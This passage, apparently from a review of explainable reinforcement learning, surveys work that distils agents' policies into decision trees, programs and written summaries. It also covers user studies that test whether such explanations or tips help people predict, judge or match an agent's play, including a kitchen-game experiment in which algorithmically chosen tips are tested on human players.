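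The researchers had predicted that the explanations would not help with merging, because the learned program used only the basic steps needed for the task and following it took no less effort than working without it. They had also predicted that the explanations would improve sorting, but the experiment did not show this. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so the null result for merging is weak support for the cognitive window.

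Ai and colleagues also compared the order in which people weighed the fruit with the steps of standard sorting methods. They concluded that explanations helped people adapt their strategies and perform better. But among people who learned merging first, those who had seen explanations used a method resembling merge sort less often, in 2.5 per cent of their test attempts compared with 10 per cent for those who had seen no explanations.

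### Explanations written by language models

Translating rules by hand takes an expert's time. Ai and colleagues tried to automate this work in the circuit study described earlier, where they found no significant benefit from explanations among 144 people. In each circuit, one component, called a gate, is faulty and a bulb stays dark. The player connects power at a chosen point, and whether the bulb lights shows which group of gates contains the fault.

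Hopper, a logic-learning system, built the strategy in five stages, inventing a new relation at each stage. The finished program chooses the test that divides the suspect gates most evenly. A test that splits eight suspects four and four gives one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives 0.54 bits. Two language models trained on code described the programs in English, and a third model combined their descriptions into an explanation.

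An earlier version of the study reported a trial in which 58 people received these explanations and 25 did not. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. Participants did much better than chance, so the practice questions may have taught them enough without any explanation. The researchers also suspected that the explanations were too elaborate for such a simple task.

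The texts make this suspicion plausible. The explanation chosen for the last stage of training is over 300 words long and introduces four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator". The experts' 38-word reference answer for the same task is to note the sizes of the two groups for each test and pick the test whose smaller group is largest.

Another of the chosen texts appears to be wrong, although the researchers had checked it. Hopper's program groups the gates whose entire output passes through the test point. The text instead describes gates that draw all their power from that point, which would be on its other side. This error may have caused some of the readers' difficulties, so the trial is weaker evidence than the Island Game that correct explanations can fail.

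The language models that graded the explanations did not reliably catch mistakes either. One explanation overlooked the way circuits can branch, so its method does not work in general, but the three graders gave it 8, 6 and 9. *Rule2Text* (2025) used language models to explain rules extracted from large databases of facts, and had people assess the explanations for accuracy and clarity. Their assessments were encouraging, though complex rules remained difficult. The evaluation did not measure whether reading the explanations helped anyone use the rules.

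## Neural policies rewritten as programs and decision trees

Researchers can rewrite a neural network's policy as a program or a decision tree, run it, and compare its score with the network's. A person might misread an explanation or forget part of it, but a computer follows a program exactly, so the score depends only on what the program contains. Rewriting a policy this way is a form of distillation, which means building a second, usually simpler system to reproduce the behaviour of a first. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 88 works on policies meant to be readable by people, and 34 of them build a stand-in for an already trained agent.

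Running the stand-in doesn't test it as advice, because a machine that executes it becomes a near-copy of the agent, and the definition of advice excludes copies. A high score shows only that a policy good enough for the task fits into a text of that size, not that anyone could learn from the text.

### Copying a network into a tree

Shapiro's decision trees classified chess positions, while the trees here choose actions. Each yes-or-no test and each final action counts as one node.

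A tree fitted only to a record of the teacher's play will sooner or later make a small mistake and reach a state that the teacher never gets into, where the record has no example to guide it. An earlier method called DAgger solves this by letting the student act and then looking up what the teacher would have done in the states the student reached. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that adds a way to concentrate on the states where mistakes do the most harm.

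1. The teacher plays, and the algorithm records each state with the teacher's action.
2. It gives each state a weight equal to the reward that the worst available action would lose there.
3. It draws a new sample from the record, in which heavily weighted states turn up more often, and fits a tree to the sample.
4. The tree plays, and the algorithm notes the states it reaches.
5. The teacher supplies its own action for each of those states, and they join the record.
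6. The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 5 and finally keeps the best tree it has produced.

The weight of a state *s* is

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *V*(*s*) is the reward that the teacher can expect from *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward it can expect if it first takes action *a* and then plays as usual. Here is an invented example from Pong, the video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. While the ball is far away, the teacher's move is worth 0.90 and the worst move 0.88, so the weight is 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move is worth −0.10 and the weight is 1. The second state will appear in the sample 50 times as often.

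Bastani and colleagues show why simple agreement with the teacher is a poor target. Their example amounts to a corridor where a side door near the left end leads to the largest prize and the right end holds a prize almost as large. The teacher walks left and takes the door. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the door but wins nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees at nearly every step and wins almost as much as the teacher.

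The weighting made the trees much smaller. In Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21 and the teacher scored a perfect 21, the smallest trees that reached a given score had these sizes:

| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with 63 tests scores 20, but gaining the last point, for a score of 21, takes 321 more tests. The smaller tree would be a better starting point for written advice, although it is the less accurate copy.

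People also helped the trees by choosing their inputs, which were numbers for the position and motion of the ball and the paddle. The teacher network played from the screen image, so the trees leave out whatever it learned about finding the ball in a picture.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 games. A checking program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this flaw. Anyone who had studied the tree to learn about the network would have formed a false belief about it, and the 50 games would not have revealed the error.

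VIPER needs a teacher it can query in new situations. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, instead use a fixed record of past play to fit a simple policy, such as a weighted sum of the inputs. Their method also gives priority to decisions that affect the reward. For a trading agent, buying and not buying yield about the same profit on most days, so a simple copy has to get the few large price movements right. A second part of the method keeps the copy close to the teacher everywhere else, because they want to explain this particular teacher and not just find the best simple trader.

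### A racing program read aloud

Unlike a decision tree, which can only test and branch, a program can also calculate. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to drive in a car-racing simulator called TORCS and then searched for a short program that drives like it. They limited the search with a sketch, a template that allows only standard feedback controllers and conditions for switching between them. The algorithm tries structures that fit the template and adjusts their numbers to bring the program's actions close to the network's. It then lets the program drive and adds the network's responses to the situations the program got into to the examples used for fitting. Without that last step, no program completed a lap.

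This is the accelerator program from the Aalborg track, in simplified notation:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  * (target - revs)
             + 0.01  * (sum of the last five values of target - revs)
             + 48.79 * (previous revs - revs)
```

As advice, the program might read: "Hold the engine speed at 0.44 on the gauge when you are on the centre line and at 0.40 otherwise. Press the accelerator harder the further you are below the target, and ease off quickly if the revs are climbing." If the revs are steady at 0.30, the program sets the acceleration to about 0.56 on the centre line and 0.40 off it. A rise of 0.01 since the last reading lowers the acceleration by 0.49, so the program mainly prevents sudden changes. The companion steering program steers towards the centre line and counteracts any sideways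 drift.

Together the programs use two of the car's 29 sensors, and they contain nothing about looking ahead, braking for a bend or choosing a line through it. The network lapped Aalborg in 1 minute 50 seconds and the program in 2 minutes 39, so most of what made the network fast is missing from the program. The condition about the centre line also adds little. On the easier training track, programs with and without such conditions lapped within a tenth of a second of each other.

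As something close to a control, Verma and colleagues also had the algorithm search the same kind of programs without a network to imitate. On the easier track, the best program it found took 127 seconds a lap, against 62 for the program based on the network and 54 for the network. The program based on the network therefore recovered 90 per cent of the network's advantage over the program found without it, measured by lap time, or 95 per cent measured by training reward. On Aalborg, the search without the network found no program that could finish within the twelve hours allowed.

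I would not be right to read these shares as the proportion of the network's knowledge that the program contains.

Verma and colleagues used imitation because a search can match a known driver more easily than it can maximise reward over a whole lap. The network may have helped mainly by guiding the search towards good programs, while the people who wrote the sketch supplied the idea of a feedback controller.

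Verma and colleagues tested the program and its teacher network on four unfamiliar tracks. The program finished all four and the network crashed on every one, which they took as an advantage of programs. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program survived because it drove slowly. They trained new networks with half as much reward for speed along the track. Of the 13 networks that learned to finish the easier track, 76 per cent also finished one of the new tracks and 69 per cent finished the other. Only 4 of 15 learned to finish Aalborg, but all four then finished both of the new tracks paired with it. Networks could therefore also handle new tracks if they drove cautiously. The original teacher drove less cautiously than the program, so the program was more useful on new tracks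 but a poor description of the teacher.

### Why a matching program can be too long

The racing program is short because it gives up much of the network's speed. Programs that keep the network's performance are often far longer. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace the tests that led to one action in such a tree, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

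Some of this length comes from the vocabulary. Suppose a paddle should move up whenever the ball is higher than the paddle, and each can be at any of 100 heights. The rule takes one line in a language that can compare the two heights. VIPER's trees for Pong can only compare one quantity at a time with a fixed number. Such a tree has to find the paddle's height and then test the ball against it, which takes 198 tests in all. Each decision uses at most eight of them, so every move is easy to trace, but a reader could study many branches before noticing that they all express the same rule. The tree becomes short only if someone adds the ball's height relative to the paddle as a quantity it can test.

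Other policies may be long because the task has many exceptions, which a better vocabulary would not remove. The two cases cannot be told apart from the length of one tree.

Trials with people would show which programs are manageable, but they are expensive. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler and colleagues looked for a substitute. They trained networks, distilled them into simpler policies of several kinds, and translated all of these into one programming language. They then measured each program's size and the time it took to choose an action. Both measures stand in for simulatability, on the assumption that people struggle with programs that are long or need many operations. To keep the comparison fair, they wrote out compact formulas in full, so that a sum with a hundred terms counts as a hundred terms.

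The tasks included landing a simulated spacecraft and playing the Atari games Pong and Seaquest. Simpler policies sometimes scored better than complex ones. No single kind of policy gave the best balance of simplicity and score on every task. The two measures led to conclusions similar to those of earlier studies with people, which is some support for using them.

They still measure effort for a machine. Giving every variable a meaningless name would barely change either measure, although familiar words helped the students who read Muggleton and colleagues' family rules. Readers are likely to struggle with a large program, but even a small one needs testing with people, as the harmful strategy in the Island Game showed.

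### Advice with reasons for an agent that is learning

In all these studies, the machine simply runs the text it receives. In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022) instead passed parts of a teacher's decision tree to a student agent that was still learning from its own rewards, which is closer to giving advice.

VIPER first turns the teacher's network into a tree. During the student's training, the teacher can give advice a limited number of times, each time sending an action and the tests in the tree that led to it. In a search-and-rescue game, for instance, a message might amount to "There is rubble here and a victim behind it, so clear the rubble." The student follows the advice and adds the tests to a tree of its own. It can then reuse the advice in any state that passes the same tests, even if the state differs in other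 ways. It reuses advice less often as training goes on, and otherwise follows the policy it is learning.

The natural control is a student that receives actions without reasons. Guo and colleagues found that reasons made learning faster and steadier in Pacman and in search and rescue, but helped only slightly in a simulated football game. Some of that gain could come from remembering advice, so a more informative comparison is with students that store advice and reuse it in exactly the same state. Two of the three methods that do this eventually reached the best score, but took significantly longer. In the 14-room version of search and rescue, students with reasons needed about 6,000 episodes to reach the teacher's level. A method that trains the teacher to decide when to give advice needed nearly 12,000, though it was so slow to run that they tried it only once.

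Reasons also helped the student recognise when advice did not apply. In one experiment, the teacher had trained in four rooms without rubble, and the student was placed in rooms with it. The student ignored advice whenever it saw rubble and the teacher's tests did not check for it. It could not have told from a bare instruction to go to the next room that the teacher had never considered rubble. Students trained this way reached the best score within 10,000 episodes, while students that started from scratch or from a copy of the teacher's network did not do so consistently.

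The result falls short of a test of written advice because the advice came in small pieces, up to 100,000 in the search-and-rescue experiments, and a student that combines enough of them has rebuilt much of the teacher's tree. Guo and colleagues designed the method with human students in mind but tested it only on machines.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can write code, so they might replace the searches that VIPER and Verma and colleagues relied on. But before crediting such a program to the trained agent, we need to know what the model could have written without it. Zheng, Ren and He (2026) measured this in *Program Distillation*. They gave language models 27 control tasks, each with a description and a weak starting program, and let the models revise the program in response to its scores, with no trained agent to copy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting programs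 averaged 0.204, the best model's programs 0.728, and networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, 0.656. If a model had watched those networks and then written programs scoring 0.7, it would have been easy to credit the networks with knowledge that the model already had or could find by trial and error.

Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, avoid most of this problem by training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, only on random formulas and their outputs. They apply it to simulated animals that graze on a grid, each controlled by a small network with 300 weights. The transformer takes a record of what an animal sensed and did, and writes a formula that behaves similarly. On average, its formulas matched the animals' choices better than those from a genetic algorithm,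 which breeds and selects candidate formulas, and it produced them much faster. The animals can then teach each other by exchanging formulas, even when their networks have different shapes.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the language with a formula that compares the amount of grass to the left, above, to the right, below and underfoot, and picks the largest. As advice, that is "Go where the grass is thickest, and stay if you are standing on it." Few policies for harder tasks will reduce to a sentence like this.

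*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests general language models on harder reconstructions. The hidden policies are 75 programs that other language models wrote for five games, rather than neural networks, so a correct program certainly exists for each. A model watches a hidden program play, can design opponents to provoke revealing behaviour, and then submits its own version. Scoring starts from the distance between a simple starter program's actions and the hidden program's actions, and the score is the share of that distance that the model's version removes. Twelve models scored between 34 and 72 per cent.

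Rahmani and colleagues then tested whether the reconstructions were useful. Five language models wrote programs to beat 20 of the hidden players, given the rules alone, the reconstructed code or the true code. All five won more often with the reconstruction than without it, and most often with the true code. Weaker players gained most. An imperfect reconstruction can therefore contain information about an agent, though knowing how to exploit a player is different from having learned to play as well as it does.

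In another comparison, the models received written summaries of the hidden program's behaviour instead of the recorded games. On a scale where 0 means identical actions, GPT-5's average distance from the hidden program was 0.17 with summaries and 0.16 with recordings. For the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.35 with summaries and 0.23 with recordings. But in Halite, a game in which one turn can involve orders for hundreds of squares, both models came closer to the hidden program with summaries.

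## Summaries of what an agent does

A trained agent may act in millions of different situations, but a person has time to look at only a handful. A decision tree with thousands of nodes covers all of them but is too long to read. A policy summary is a short account of the agent's overall behaviour, given either as selected video clips or as text. Researchers usually build summaries so that people can judge an agent or anticipate what it will do, and their experiments seldom ask people to play the game themselves. But a written summary of a strong player looks a lot like a page of tips, so researchers could also test whether it helps people play better.

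### Choosing which moments to show

The simplest summary is a recording of the agent at work, but most of a recording is dull. A self-driving car might spend an hour of it stuck in traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that picks out the moments when the agent's choice matters most. It defines the importance of a state *s* as

*I*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*),

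where *Q* means the same as in VIPER's weights. If the agent always takes the action it values most, the two formulas give the same number.

Here are some invented values for Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase:

| Situation | Best move | Worst move | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 310 | 300 | 10 |
| Ghost one step behind | 300 | 40 | 260 |
| Power pellet in reach, ghosts close | 620 | 380 | 240 |

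A summary limited to two clips would leave out the corridor. In the experiments, the algorithm processed 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps, each ending ten steps after the important moment. The most important moments often look alike, so a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary and replaces that clip only if the new moment is more important. This lets less important but different situations stay in the summary.

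Amir and Amir point out two weaknesses in the measure. First, it depends on the worst action, which a competent agent would never choose. If two moves at a junction are worth 300 and 299 and a third, which runs into a ghost, is worth 20, the junction scores 280 and outranks everything in the table, although the choice there is not difficult. Second, the values come from the agent, so if a poorly trained agent has not learned that something is dangerous, the summary will not show the danger.

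To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three agents on Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people who compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most in comparing the two weaker agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. Participants often explained their choice by saying that they had seen one of the two get caught.

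These people learned to recognise good play, but the experiments provide no evidence that they could play any better themselves.

### Explaining one decision in words

Text can state the reason for an agent's action, which someone watching a clip has to guess. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) produced explanations in three stages. Their agents were a medic and an engineer in a simulated search and rescue, where the engineer clears rubble that may hide victims.

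1. Fit a decision tree to a record of the agent's actions.
2. For the state in question, follow the tree from the top to the chosen action and list the tests along the way.
3. Give a language model a description of the task, some worked examples, the list of tests and the action, and ask it to explain the action.

The list is informative partly because of what it omits. If rubble is in view but the tests concern only unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring and ignoring the rubble. In a trial with 32 people, participants preferred the language model's explanations to sentences made from a template, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations to the model's.

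In a follow-up, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-4's explanations by hand, with and without the tree. Some of the explained moves could belong to either of two strategies: clearing rubble and rescuing victims as they turned up, or searching every room first. When the agent was searching first, GPT-4 named the strategy correctly in 90 per cent of these cases if it had the tests from the tree, but never if it had only samples of the agent's behaviour or only the description of the task. Without the tree, it explained the moves as if the agent would go straight to the rescue, the way a sensible agent would.

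In an advice test, a reader who believed the false explanation might have done the task better than one who believed the true one, because the 2023 study used the search-first agent as its example of a poor policy. Some of the advice's benefit may come from what the model already knew, as with programs written by language models, so the control advice should come from the same model, given no record of the agent.

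### Summarising whole games

An explanation of one move is too specific to serve as advice. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise an agent's behaviour over many games. Their system, SySLLM, uses fixed rules to turn each observation and action into a sentence, such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left." It then gives GPT-4 Turbo these sentences and a description of the task. If the text is too long, the system summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries. The language model writes several versions, and the system measures how far each one's meaning is from the average. It keeps the version whose distance is in the middle, which is meant to be neither too general nor too peculiar.

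They applied it to nine agents, most of them in small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava, and two in Crafter, a survival game that resembles Minecraft. Some of the resulting statements could go straight into a page of advice, such as opening the red door before the blue one. Others would not help a player, such as that the agent finishes in 15 to 25 steps, or that it struggles with the more advanced achievements in Crafter.

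Six graduate students who worked with such agents watched two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's text covered 84 per cent of the experts' points, and the experts supported 84 per cent of its claims, with half credit for partial matches. Some of the unsupported 16 per cent comes from those partial matches, and some claims may have been true of games the experts did not see, so the figure does not measure how often SySLLM made things up. However, the experts followed the same writing instructions as the language model, which probably made the summaries more alike. All the experts who judged one agent rejected a claim that it frequently checks for walls. Nobody could have confirmed this claim from a video, because any checking would happen inside the network.

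One precaution against invented observations is to require evidence. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses prompts that require a language model to support its major observations about a batch of games with quotations, each labelled with its game. Readers can use these to check that an event happened, but not that it was typical.

Researchers can also measure whether an unsupported sentence does harm. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies the notes that a language-model agent leaves for its successor on a task. The researchers restore the task to the moment of the handover, then run the successor four times with the original notes and four times with the suspect sentence replaced by filler of similar length. They check whether the successor's behaviour changes. The same substitution would work on a policy summary, one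 claim at a time.

### How researchers score summaries

Admoni and colleagues also ran a study with 192 people, in which the result depended on the test. After watching an agent, participants rated a written SySLLM summary and a set of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and 75.5 per cent preferred the text. They then saw one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three short videos. Those who saw text did not do statistically significantly better than those who saw clips.

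In the 2025 search-and-rescue study, too, people's preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. Its 29 participants predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. With explanations based on the decision tree, the odds of a correct prediction were four times as high as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on samples of behaviour. These ratios suggest that people predicted less accurately with the behaviour-based explanations than with none. Yet participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds. Some admitted in interviews that an explanation did not fit the agent they had watched, but they liked it anyway because it could have been true of a different one. Participants also could not tell which explanations contained invented facts.

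Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people what an agent was trying to do. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating power pellets and ghosts, one for staying alive and one for dying quickly. Guessing among the four goals would be right 25 per cent of the time. People were right 53 per cent of the time when they saw a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, and 35 per cent when they saw the rewards it expected over its next 40 steps. They were right 29 per cent of the time with a sentence describing its next action, and 22.5 per cent with a picture highlighting what had influenced the action. Participants said they understood the sentence about as well as the video, but when they felt very confident in an answer based on the sentence, they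 were right 21 per cent of the time.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what an explanation enables people to do. They list tests such as predicting the agent's action or goal and saying what would have to change for it to act differently. For people and agents who work as a team, they also list task performance. They note that people may do well at the task without any explanation, which is the problem control advice is meant to solve.

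Tests of whether the reader plays better are very rare. A survey that Towers and colleagues cite found user studies of any kind in only 16 of 74 papers on explaining such agents. In *Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations*, Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues (2020) scored explanations by how well the learner played, which they contrast with the usual practice of scoring predictions. But their learner was a program that played an arithmetic game against a teacher, which sometimes told it how many points better or worse another move would have been. Learners with these explanations needed the fewest examples to win most of their games, but adding demonstrations brought no further benefit, and the researchers concluded that the data did not confirm their hypothesis overall. The explanations were also numbers about single moves, so the study did not test a summary.

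| Test | What the reader does | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Rates summaries or picks a favourite | Admoni and colleagues; both search-and-rescue studies |
| Choosing the better agent | Backs one of two agents | Amir and Amir |
| Recognition | Matches a summary to an agent or a goal | Admoni and colleagues; Towers and colleagues |
| Prediction | Names the agent's next action | The 2025 search-and-rescue study |
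| Spotting a flaw | Finds where the agent will fail | None directly; the agent that tries to die comes closest |
| Playing better | Does the task | Tulli and colleagues, with a program as reader |

### Predicting an agent and playing like it

Someone who could predict an agent's every move could play as well as the agent by making those moves. Nobody in these studies predicted nearly that well, and a reader who predicts only some of the moves may play well or badly.

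A prediction test counts every mistake equally, but in a game some mistakes matter more than others, as the corridor example of Bastani and colleagues showed. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) gave examples of an agent's behaviour to two kinds of program. One copied what the agent had done in similar states. The other inferred a reward that would explain the agent's behaviour, then planned how to earn it. The researchers scored each program on how many of the agent's other actions it predicted and how much reward its own policy would earn. In Pac-Man, the copying program predicted more accurately, but the two played about equally well. In a simulation of HIV treatment, the copying program predicted poorly from one set of examples, but its policy earned nearly as much reward as the agent's.

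Lage and colleagues also tested 147 people, but only on predicting the agent's actions. In the HIV simulation, most people copied from similar cases, and accuracy was 45 per cent when the examples suited copying and 33 per cent when they suited inferring a goal. In a grid world, the choice of examples made no difference, but people who described inferring a goal predicted 66 per cent of actions correctly, against 27 per cent for those who described copying. Readers can therefore learn very different amounts from the same summary, even when they only have to predict what the agent will do.

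It is also possible to know an agent's strategy but not its next move, or the reverse. One search-and-rescue agent ignored everyone and moved in a fixed pattern. Given the tests from the decision tree, GPT-4 recognised this strategy 80 per cent of the time but predicted the next move only 40 per cent of the time. Given samples of behaviour, it recognised the strategy 5 per cent of the time but predicted the move 65 per cent of the time, because it could see that the agent kept going north and south.

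Another reason prediction tests are usually easier than play is that the test states come from the agent's own games, so a reader never faces the unfamiliar positions that would follow their own mistakes. DAgger trains decision trees on such positions, but a human reader has no equivalent. A good predictive summary will also describe the agent's faults, which a player should not copy.

High predictive accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a summary would make good advice. A machine could test the summary as advice directly. *PopGen* (2026) turns written descriptions of behaviour into agents that serve as training partners for another agent. A language model either follows the description as it plays, writes a program from it, or writes a reward function for a new network to learn from. The researchers then measure how closely each agent sticks to its description. The same method could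 test advice if the description were a policy summary and the researchers measured the game score instead. The reward function would suit this test least, because the new network would discover much of its play for itself.

*From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, a 2026 study, had a system learn written rules from agents' past attempts and tested the rules on new tasks. The success rate was 3.75 points higher with rules drawn from step-by-step records than with rules drawn from compact summaries, but even the better rules did slightly worse than a fixed prompt. Summaries may leave out details that a player needs.

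### Summaries for supervisors

The people who build summaries could fairly reply that they never meant them to teach anyone to act like the agent. Amir and Amir wanted to help people choose between agents, decide how much freedom to give one, and be ready to take over from a self-driving car. A passenger can do all of this without learning to drive like the car. If an agent's skill lies outside the human window, no text can teach people to play like it, but a summary might still warn them where it tends to fail. Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose, much as people get by with rough ideas of what their pets are thinking.

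This is a good reason not to dismiss a summary just because it fails the advice test. It is also a reason to test whether summaries help people supervise the agent, which preference ratings do not measure. Someone who finds an account convincing, cannot tell which parts are invented and feels sure of a wrong answer is poorly placed to supervise the agent. A better trial would let people watch the agent and stop it when they expected it to fail. It would have to count needless interruptions as well as missed failures, since the operators at the Hoogovens steel mill made both mistakes.

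## Tips and planning instructions for human decision makers

Two groups of researchers each computed a strong policy, turned some or all of it into short written advice, gave the advice to randomly chosen people, and measured how well those people did the task. Most work on policy summaries doesn't include this kind of experiment. One group produced single tips aimed at mistakes people were already making, while the other wrote out whole strategies as flowcharts and instructions.

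### A kitchen that loses its chef

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, built a game in which the player manages a virtual kitchen and has to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the player assigns these jobs to three virtual workers. The chef cooks a burger in 4 steps, the sous-chef in 8 and the server in 12. Plating takes the chef 6 steps, the sous-chef 2 and the server 1. Players find out these times only by assigning the jobs.

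The hard part is knowing when to leave a worker idle. If the server is free and the only available job is cooking, the player can have the server start cooking, which is slow, or keep the server idle until a burger is ready to plate.

In the normal version, people played three rounds with a full staff, and the best possible time was 20 steps. In the disrupted version, they played two rounds with a full staff and then four without the chef, for which the best possible time was 34 steps. Under the best strategy, the server never cooks when there is a full staff but has to cook two of the four burgers when the chef is gone, despite being very slow at it.

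### Finding the costliest mistake

The researchers recorded people playing without tips, 183 in the normal version and 172 in the disrupted one. They also used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to play well. A program then searched for the single rule that would save the recorded players the most time. Each candidate rule assigned a particular job to a particular worker.

To score a rule, the program goes through the recorded games and finds every moment at which the rule would have changed the player's action. The estimated benefit is the average, over the games, of

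Σ [*Q*(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *a* is what the player did in state *s*, *a*′ is what the rule prescribes, and *Q* has the same meaning as in VIPER's weights. Every time step costs one point, so a difference of 3 means three steps saved.

Suppose, as an invented example, that having the chef plate a burger wastes 4 steps and that players do it in half their games. A rule against it would save an average of 2 steps per game. If players also waste 0.1 steps in every game by chopping in a slightly inefficient order, correcting that would save only 0.1 steps per game. VIPER also concentrates on decisions where mistakes do the most harm, but it does not account for what a human player would do without help.

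The estimate assumes that adopting the rule won't much change the situations players get into. The assumption is convenient because the researchers had no recordings of people following each rule, but a useful rule may well lead players into unfamiliar situations.

Rules about individual burgers proved too complicated for people. The researchers therefore merged the rules that gave the same job to the same worker, and kept only the number of times the worker should do it. The winning tips were "Chef should never plate" for the normal version and "Server should cook twice" for the disrupted one. In pilot studies, people could not apply combinations of tips.

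Bastani and colleagues compared these with tips from two other sources. After their games, the first players had chosen from a list of 13 or 14 tips the one they thought would most help others. The most popular were "Strategically leave some workers idle" and, for the disrupted version, "Server should cook once". The best players favoured the same tips, although "Server should cook twice" was also on the list. The other source was a simpler program that looked for actions common in near-perfect play, without considering how much time they saved. It produced "Chef should chop once" and "Sous-chef should plate twice", both of which are true of the best strategies.

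### What the tips achieved

The main experiment included 1,317 new players in the normal version and 1,011 in the disrupted one. The researchers randomly gave each player one of the three tips or none. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, in *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, report these average times for the final round:

| Tip | Normal version (best possible: 20) | Disrupted version (best possible: 34) |
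|---|---|---|
| None | 23.86 | 37.82 |
| From the algorithm | 22.99 | 37.14 |
| From other players | 24.06 | 37.62 |
| From simple statistics | 24.04 | 38.37 |

The algorithm's tip was significantly better than every alternative in both versions. The main paper gives its average in the normal version as 22.5. The tip from other players can serve as control advice, because it is about as long as the algorithm's and reflects what people thought for themselves. If the best possible time is taken as the teacher's score, readers of the algorithm's tip closed 26 per cent of the gap between the control group and the teacher in the normal version, and 13 per cent in the disrupted one.

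The algorithm's tip had a larger effect on a minority of people than the averages show. In the disrupted version, 19 per cent of people given the algorithm's tip played a perfect final round, compared with less than 1 per cent in every other group. In the normal version, the figures were 35 per cent with the algorithm's tip and 24 to 29 per cent in the other groups.

The algorithm predicted that the tip would save the average player who adopted it 2.1 steps in the normal version and 1.8 in the disrupted one. Compared with players who had no tip, the actual savings were only about 0.9 and 0.7 steps, partly because many people did not follow the tip.

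Players given the tip about the sous-chef's plating were about half a step slower than players given no tip. Like the three-move strategy in the Island Game, the tip was correct but still did harm. Bastani and colleagues point out that plating happens late in the game, when players have little chance to reorganise, and that the bottleneck is cooking. Players given the tip did not know how to adapt the rest of their play to it.

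The results come from fairly persistent players. Of the 1,965 people who started the disrupted version, 1,011 are in the analysis. The researchers excluded people for reasons such as failing attention checks or not finishing a round within 45 steps. They ran all the groups at the same time, which guards against differences in recruitment, but a confusing tip could still have made some people give up.

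### Following a tip and learning from it

Many players at first ignored the advice to have the server cook twice. They had just learned, with a full staff, that the server should not cook at all. The proportion who followed the advice more than doubled over the four rounds but remained below the proportion who followed the other players' tip, which was to have the server cook once. People given no tip had the server cook once about as often as those given that tip, so it mostly recommended what people would have done anyway.

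Players' comments describe mixed results from following the algorithm's tip. One player found it counterintuitive, but tried it after running into trouble without it and did better. Another tried it in two rounds, did badly both times and went back to ignoring it.

To test whether people learned more than their tip stated, the researchers checked how often each group followed rules it had not been given. Players with the algorithm's tip increasingly had the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once. Both rules are part of the best strategy, and no group had received the one about chopping. People given the plating tip did not discover the algorithm's tip, that the server should cook twice.

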